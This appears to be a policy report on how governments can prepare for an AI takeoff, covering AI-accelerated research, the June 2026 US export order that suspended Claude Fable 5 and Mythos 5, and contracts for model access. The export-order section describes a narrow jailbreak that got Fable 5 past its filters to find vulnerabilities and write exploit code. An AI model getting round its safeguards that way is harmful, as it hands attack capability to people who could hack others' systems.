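# How governments can prepare for a superintelligence takeoff: model access, computing capacity and verification agreements

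## What a takeoff would change for governments

In AI policy, a takeoff is a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Some researchers use the terms "intelligence explosion" or "recursive self-improvement" instead, though not always with the same meaning. A takeoff could lead to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human experts in nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) Governments care about the speed because most of a takeoff could happen in the time a ministry needs to plan and build a data centre, and a government might not be able to get later what it lacked at the start.

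A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train one by running huge amounts of data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, so most of the leading companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs as "open-weight" models. Running a trained model is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, which means chips, data centres and the power to run them.

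In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out that training is a large fixed cost however many people later use the model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country. A country that skips training altogether can therefore still need a great deal of compute for inference.

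### Four groups of states

The United States is currently the main host state, meaning the state whose law governs the companies that make frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a count by South Korea's science ministry in which American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight. Private AI investment that year was nearly $286 billion in the United States and a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state-directed money.

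China is the only other country with developers near the frontier. The third group is the middle powers, such as Britain, Japan, Germany and South Korea, which have real economic or technical weight but no leading frontier developer. They have bargaining power because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory that the American chip industry cannot work without. The fourth group is most of the world's states, which have neither the models nor a place in the supply chain that would give them influence.

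Compute is even more concentrated than model-making. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of world AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. For October 2025, they count the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 combined. The numbers come from a dataset of GPU clusters kept by the research group Epoch AI, so the proportions are probably more reliable than the totals. They are also a year old, but the gap seems unlikely to have narrowed since. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, compared with a hoped-for €30 billion in public and private money for the EU's planned "gigafactories".

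### What a government may lack

The most obvious gap is access to the best models. A foreign customer can use them only if the company is willing to sell and its host state allows it. State controls have already cut off access once, when a US export-control directive of June 2026 led Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend two of them for all users. Open-weight models are a partial substitute. Abecassis and colleagues put their lag behind closed models at three months in some capabilities and more than six months overall, and they expect security agencies to oppose publication once open models become dangerous enough. A six-month lag is tolerable when progress is slow, but during a takeoff it could leave a state several generations of models behind.

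Even a state with guaranteed access to a model, or a copy of its weights, may lack the computing capacity to run it at the scale the state needs. More chips for running the model (inference) mean more AI workers operating at once on tasks such as cyber defence, drug design or detecting tax fraud. AI developers want those chips for their own research too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI proves effective at AI research, developers will have strong reasons to keep scarce chips for themselves, and outside customers without their own capacity may be served last.

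Finally, governments lack knowledge of what others are building. This affects the host state as well as foreign governments, since the most capable systems sit unreleased inside companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, known to outside reviewers only by codenames. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looked only at public models could still argue that the company's rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, but that the acceleration is visible once the internal models are included. A ministry that carefully tracked public releases would thus have drawn the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic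 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that policymakers struggle to tell how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependence and weakness for states that cannot build frontier models themselves. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems depends on a supplier that can copy sensitive data, degrade the service or cut it off, hold back the newest capabilities, and set the terms of trade. Government use makes this dependence worse, because citizens cannot opt out of public services such as tax collection the way a private firm can change suppliers. A state that limits adoption to stay independent becomes weaker as others pull ahead in productivity, science and military operations, and the gap widens further if the leading models speed up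 their own development. A footnote in the memo adds a third outcome, which may best describe the position of the poorest states. A country without access to frontier models could be shut out of whole economic sectors, whatever it was willing to pay.

Forethought, a research organisation, expects superintelligence to come from US companies, run in US data centres and fall under US jurisdiction. As an example of the result, it describes an economy in which the United States produces 99% of world output. That is speculation, and Forethought's essay also includes a good argument against it. AI creates value only in combination with factories, trusted brands, expert know-how and physical labour, most of which lie outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to the owners of these other inputs. But this argument assumes that the middle powers keep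 their access to AI.

The choice is also less stark than the memo suggests. The memo proposes that the middle powers build a frontier model together, and presenting every other option as intolerable helps its case. Brookings starts from the same dependence but recommends a more modest goal, which is enough capacity, choice and bargaining power that no single supplier can halt a country's most important systems. On that view, dependence is a matter of degree, and a government can reduce it by holding chips in reserve, writing software that can move between suppliers, and keeping an open-weight model as a fallback. These measures would not close the gap with the frontier. They would mostly give the government more time after a cut-off, and the value of that time depends on how fast AI is advancing.

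### Whether a takeoff has begun

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published more about its own acceleration than its rivals have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure overstates the true gain. In a test of how much a model can speed up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up eleven months later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

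Those results come from tasks that somebody else had defined. Deciding what to work on is harder, and the evidence that models can do it is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time. Since the company picked moments where the human had room to improve, the result is little evidence of who has better judgement in general. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that by September Anthropic was crediting Claude with leading about a quarter of its research and development. The company had still found no sustained twofold acceleration in overall progress.

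An outside assessment in November cast doubt on that last point. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that the company's scores on a composite index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to people who remained in charge. It also reports METR's wider range for the whole speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times.

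There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. The baseline years may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed on some points. Above all, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details could help others go faster. That may well be right, but it means governments have to take the central finding on trust.

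Anthropic uses the twofold mark as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to risk. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, or the company expects it to be, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's earlier models, from mid-July. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

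Faster progress is one thing and progress that feeds on itself is another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the supply of researchers, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model it occurs when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

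return to research × research effort gained per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort going into it have both roughly tripled each year. It puts the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have had to raise research productivity by at least that much.

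The paper gives only a rough estimate of the actual figure. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. If AI went from no help to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey over that period, each point added about 9% (the sixteenth root of four is about 1.09), well short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is too high. They also think the return per point is rising, which makes a past average a less reliable guide to the next model.

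METR's later polls suggest how quickly that could change. Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted, double their estimate a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points above the older one. This inference is uncertain, since people overrate their own gains and human labour is only one of several inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues list others that could run short, such as compute for experiments and good data. They also note that politics could slow progress, as local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that analysis is redacted.

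Forecasters have mostly expected something slower. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. By contrast, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that some AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. The METR forecasts predate nearly all the evidence above. More recently, at least one well-informed forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, guessed too low; thezvi reports that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

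A takeoff in the loose sense has probably started inside at least one company, though METR looked only at Anthropic. It is unclear whether the process can sustain itself. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but this holds only if the acceleration compounds.

### Lead times

Governments face a timing problem even if that question stays unsettled. Anthropic says the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would take, now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. If the doubling time holds steady, that length grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power *m*/*d* during a project that lasts *m* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months.

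| Length of the government's project | Growth in task length if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold |

A data centre that takes 24 months to build spans six doublings at the faster rate. If planners sized it for models that handle 12-hour tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in early 2026, it would open when models could handle 768-hour tasks, or nearly five months of full-time work for one person. This 64-fold increase is not a forecast, because the trend rests on a few years of data, mostly from software work. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, because its tests could not measure longer tasks. But even the slower rate gives an 11-fold increase, which is enough to upset a plan.

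Public projects also tend to start late. The European Commission announced its gigafactory programme in February 2025, and Abecassis and colleagues were counting on five of the sites by 2027. The Commission opened the tender on 30 July 2026, more than four doublings after the announcement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if technology speeds up while human thought, negotiation and official timetables do not, the effect is the same as slowing institutions down. If the technological change of the past century had arrived at its actual pace but people had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, they would have made worse decisions about it. Official timetables can already be slow. The US drug regulator, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held the key meeting on the first Covid vaccine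 almost a month after the trial results. AI advisers could help officials think faster, but shortening a statutory notice period would still require changing the statute.

### The cost of being early

The opposite mistake is to spend heavily on a takeoff that comes late or never. Anthropic describes a future in which the trend bends because scaling stops paying, or because chips and electricity run short, although the company thinks it unlikely. Early hardware also loses its rank quickly even if progress continues at an ordinary pace. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, against $3 billion in 2025. A state that had bought a cluster of the first rank in 2025 would own, three years later, something with a seventh of the leader's price tag. (The memo warns that these projections are unreliable.)

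The paper responds that acting early preserves options. If AI stalls, governments will have lost little by coordinating, and the infrastructure will still serve national needs. This is convincing for some purchases and much less so for others. Data centres for inference would be useful in almost any future, because today's models could do far more than they are used for. Anthropic reports, for example, that a single security programme found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks, faster than anyone could patch them. Buying a national frontier model is much riskier. Near-frontier Chinese models are available very cheaply, and Brookings accepts that this weakens the commercial case for building another.

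Contracts for access, testing rights and duties to report incidents cost little by comparison, and if a takeoff never comes, a government that signed them will mostly have lost some officials' time. Agreements to share or limit power also cost little, but states may be willing to sign them only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought wants the middle powers to take superintelligence seriously, but admits that alerting them to it risks bringing it sooner.

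## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, a licensing order from the US Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two strongest models from nearly all their users. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips for years, but it had never enforced export controls against an AI model. The case is the clearest example so far of foreign customers losing access to a frontier model because of a decision by the host state.

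### Launch and shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers for a total of thousands of hours to look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round such safeguards.

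Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to an administration official cited in Axios' *Scoop*, the government then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, mentions reports that the talks ended with a ninety-minute ultimatum.

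At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes its main terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model. The requirement covered every destination and every foreign person "wherever located", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

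US export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night.

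Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' products. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected customers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists internal tools, coding environments and automated agents among the routes. To filter by nationality, Anthropic would have needed every business that built on its models to check the status of its own users.

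Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone. Customers lost the newest generation, which had been available to them for only three days.

### How export law reached use over the internet

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once and needs no public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

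Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

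It is legally unclear whether answering a prompt counts as releasing technology. A user in Paris exchanges text with the model, while the weights stay on servers in the United States. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

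The government could reply in two ways. The first is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If the answers can be used to make a copy, giving someone access to the model looks more like transferring it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the regulations already deal with a similar case. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code that people write.

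The second reply is that individual answers may count as technology if they contain information needed to build or use something controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026) considers this arguable in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and listed no such items, so the theory fits the order poorly. Weights are a much easier case, since anyone who receives a copy of them receives the technology.

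Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Even a strong case would have done little to help foreign users, because the models went offline within hours and lawsuits take much longer.

Christakis convincingly explains why the order distinguished between users by nationality. The administration seems to have wanted the models withdrawn for everybody, including Americans, but no American law gave it a quick way to do that. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and they exempt "informational materials". The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government make companies produce things. No agency can recall an AI model the way the drug regulator can recall a medicine. Export control was the strongest tool ready to use, and it treats foreigners differently from Americans. The United States made the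 same distinction in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely at home.

The Commerce Department issued the order quickly, without outside checks. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had relied on, what criteria would restore access, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for new technology controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications, by contrast, also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

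### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order, but officials explained it elsewhere. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that gave users something close to a cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and used export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger, which might take a few weeks. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

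In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the jailbreak was narrow and mostly amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already known. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that the government's standard, if applied to all companies, would stop new frontier models from reaching the market. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said this power needed a transparent process set down in law and based on technical facts.

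Anthropic's later tests support its account of this jailbreak. Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the government has published nothing to contradict the results. Christakis also cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading.

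The wider worry, that someone could get past Fable 5's filters, is harder to dismiss. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters added, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. A government that hears of a possible bypass on a Friday cannot wait two weeks for a careful comparison of models, but it could ask for a short pause and explain why.

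Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order. But a grudge is less likely to have been the only motive, because two weeks after the order the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

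### How allies reacted

Washington had not consulted its allies. The European Commission's spokesman said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was studying the consequences for European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected reactions from British, French and German politicians. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

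Some of the alarm was inaccurate. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had lost Fable 5, but few hospitals can have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days. Many politicians also described the order as a weapon against Europe, although Americans lost the models as well. The strongest criticism is about who the order covered, since it shut out French engineers defending hospital networks but did not apply to American criminals. The Decoder found European experts divided on the remedy. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

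### The return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" access to Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic described the first beneficiaries as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days.

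Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. But as of 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for foreign members of Glasswing.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models for testing, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a share of its compute for government research. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal", a remark relevant to White House influence over later releases.

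### Testing a contract against the order

Access is crisis-proof if its terms would hold even if the host state, the company or the market turned against the user. The June order is a real case against which to test familiar contract terms. Suppose a European ally's health ministry has a signed contract for Fable 5 and uses it to maintain hospital software and sort referral letters. Suppose also that the model has been on sale for a year, long enough for hospitals to rely on it. The order arrives at 11:21 on a Friday night, local time. Because the ministry is a foreign person, Anthropic would need a licence to keep serving it. The table gives the likely result under six terms, though a real contract's exact wording could change it.

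| Term | Effect on the ministry's service | Cost to the company | Cost to the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime guarantee | Stops; the ministry gets credits or damages at most | Payouts to many customers at once | None |
| Notice period | Stops; damages at most | Keeping older models on sale for longer | None, unless the state itself must give notice |
| Compliance-with-law exception | Stops, usually without damages | None; the clause protects the company | None |
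| Second supplier | Continues on another, probably weaker model | Lost sales and bargaining power | Customers may move to foreign suppliers |
| Weights in escrow on home soil | Continues only if the ministry may already run the copy | Risk of theft; no way to monitor use | Loss of control over a powerful model |
| Standing licence between governments | Continues if the company keeps a service open for licensed users | Running a separate service; screening its users | Gives up the power to cut off an ally quickly |

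An uptime guarantee of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. Fable 5 was off for about 18 of June's 30 days, an uptime of roughly 40%. Cloud companies usually compensate for such failures with credits against future bills, which are of little use to a hospital whose software has stopped working. A larger penalty would not have changed the outcome, because no company will risk criminal charges to avoid paying damages. Uptime guarantees work for failures that the supplier can prevent by spending more, such as broken servers.

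A 90-day notice clause has the same weakness, since Anthropic itself had only hours' warning and could not have given the ministry more. The clause is still worth having, because companies also retire models and change prices for commercial reasons. Protection against government orders would require a promise of notice from the US government, which would be reluctant to give one. If officials believe that a dangerous flaw is open, they will not want to leave it open for another 90 days. They might accept a delay for a few screened government users, whom they have less reason to fear.

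Most commercial contracts excuse a party from doing what the law forbids. This exception would have protected Anthropic from a claim by the ministry, and removing it would have given the ministry money without restoring its service. It would be more useful to keep the exception and have the company promise to cut off no more than an order requires, show the ministry the order, and apply for a licence on its behalf the same day. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply, so Anthropic could have requested a licence for one allied ministry in June. It is unclear whether Commerce would have approved it. The first exemptions took two weeks and went to American organisations.

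A second supplier would have kept the hospitals' software running. The quickest replacement was Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. GPT-5.5 was also available. But a second American company gives only partial protection, as the limits on GPT-5.6 showed later that month. An open-weight model on the ministry's own computers would be safer, since a new American order could not switch it off. Suppliers outside the United States were quick to promote alternatives. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised access without borders (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Japan's Sakana promoted a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", a sales claim that buyers should test.

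Switching to another model takes preparation. Greenberg Traurig warns that some products move automatically to the newest model, so a customer may not know which model it is using until that model disappears. A replacement may need its own checks on data handling and accuracy. A health ministry would need to finish these checks and rehearse the switch before an emergency. It would also have to accept weaker performance, which in June meant going back one generation.

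### Weights in escrow

Escrow looks like a stronger remedy. The company deposits a copy of the weights with a neutral agent in the ministry's country, and the agent gives it to the ministry if the company stops the service. The ministry could then run the model without the company, provided it had enough chips.

Sending weights abroad is the clearest case of an export, so the deposit itself could require American permission. The handover could also be illegal, because Lutnick's letter covered "transfer (in-country)", which in export law includes passing an item to a new user within the same foreign country, such as from an agent in Berlin to a ministry there. The letter bound Anthropic, and it is unclear how far it would have bound an independent agent, but BIS could write to the agent too. An agent with American customers or suppliers would probably obey, and the ministry would then be unable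 to get the weights when it needed them.

The ministry could avoid this by receiving the weights under an export licence and running the model itself from the start. If the company were then ordered to cut off access, it would have nothing to switch off. A domestic data centre does not give the same protection if the company still operates the model. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, says in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that hosting in France may help in negotiations but would not prevent a cut-off.

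Few companies would agree to hand over their weights, and Washington would have good reason to object. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a ministry that held Fable's weights would hold most of what makes Mythos dangerous. Anthropic could no longer monitor use or update the classifiers, and a thief who copied the file could run the model without them. The ministry's copy would also fall behind newer models, especially during a takeoff. Escrow makes most sense for an older model that is good enough for essential services and no longer dangerous by the standards of the day.

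### A standing licence

Permission agreed before a crisis is the better protection, and it could take the form of the 26 June exemption. Lutnick allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, so nobody had to check each person's nationality. Two governments could agree in advance to put an allied health ministry on such a list and keep it there if Commerce later restricted the model for everyone else.

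It would need two additions. First, the licence should bind the host state for a fixed time and require consultation before any withdrawal, because users have no protection from an official who can change the list by letter. Second, the company must have a duty to keep serving the users on the list. American customers needed no licence in June but still lost both models, because Anthropic had no separate service for users it could lawfully supply. The ministry's contract should therefore provide for such a service, with accounts the company has checked beforehand.

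This promise is risky for the host state because, if a jailbreak really were catastrophic, an attacker could get in through an exempted ministry with poor security. Washington might reasonably insist on security inspections, a short list of permitted uses, and a right to suspend a particular ministry's access after a breach. An ally could also offer something in return, as countries do when they host data centres in exchange for access parity.

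The United States also has its own reason to agree. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order led other governments to see American AI as a risk, and that the most readily available alternatives are Chinese. They cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Much of that growth must have come before June, and low prices probably explain a good part of it. The order gave customers already tempted to leave another reason to do so, and a licence that survived the next such order would remove that reason for the allies on the list.

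## How the United States government obtains models from its own companies

American law governs the leading AI companies, but it gives the federal government no general right to test or use their models. Officials have to ask for a model, buy it, or force a company to supply it. They tried all three in 2026. By October, the Pentagon had given up a model that its staff had been using in a war.

### Testing by agreement

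The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the federal government. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, and it has renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

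The agreements let officials examine a model before and after its public release. Companies often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions helps evaluators learn what someone could do with stolen weights or a good jailbreak, whereas asking a commercial model to plan a cyberattack mostly tests its filters. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and some of the work can take place in classified settings.

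By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement does not break this number down by company or date, so it is hard to tell whether every developer shows CAISI its strongest internal model, or how long testers have access to it.

No statute establishes CAISI or requires developers to give it anything. The commerce secretary's directives define its role, and a new administration can change the terms of its agreements, as happened with those from 2024. Testing a model doesn't give officials the power to stop its release. Government testers saw Claude Fable 5 before its launch, but officials had to use the June export order to stop it. The agreements cover evaluation and research, so other agencies that want to use a model still have to buy it.

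Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a second testing programme, in which the National Security Agency runs voluntary tests under an executive order of 2 June. OpenAI said in July that it supported federal testing and named CAISI as a body that could run it. As long as both programmes are voluntary, a company that dislikes one can presumably favour the other.

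### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

A purchase gives the government the right to use a model on terms that the supplier must also accept. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over those terms, and the lawsuits that followed made much of their negotiation public.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

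Anthropic's policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to block prohibited uses.

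In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

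Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

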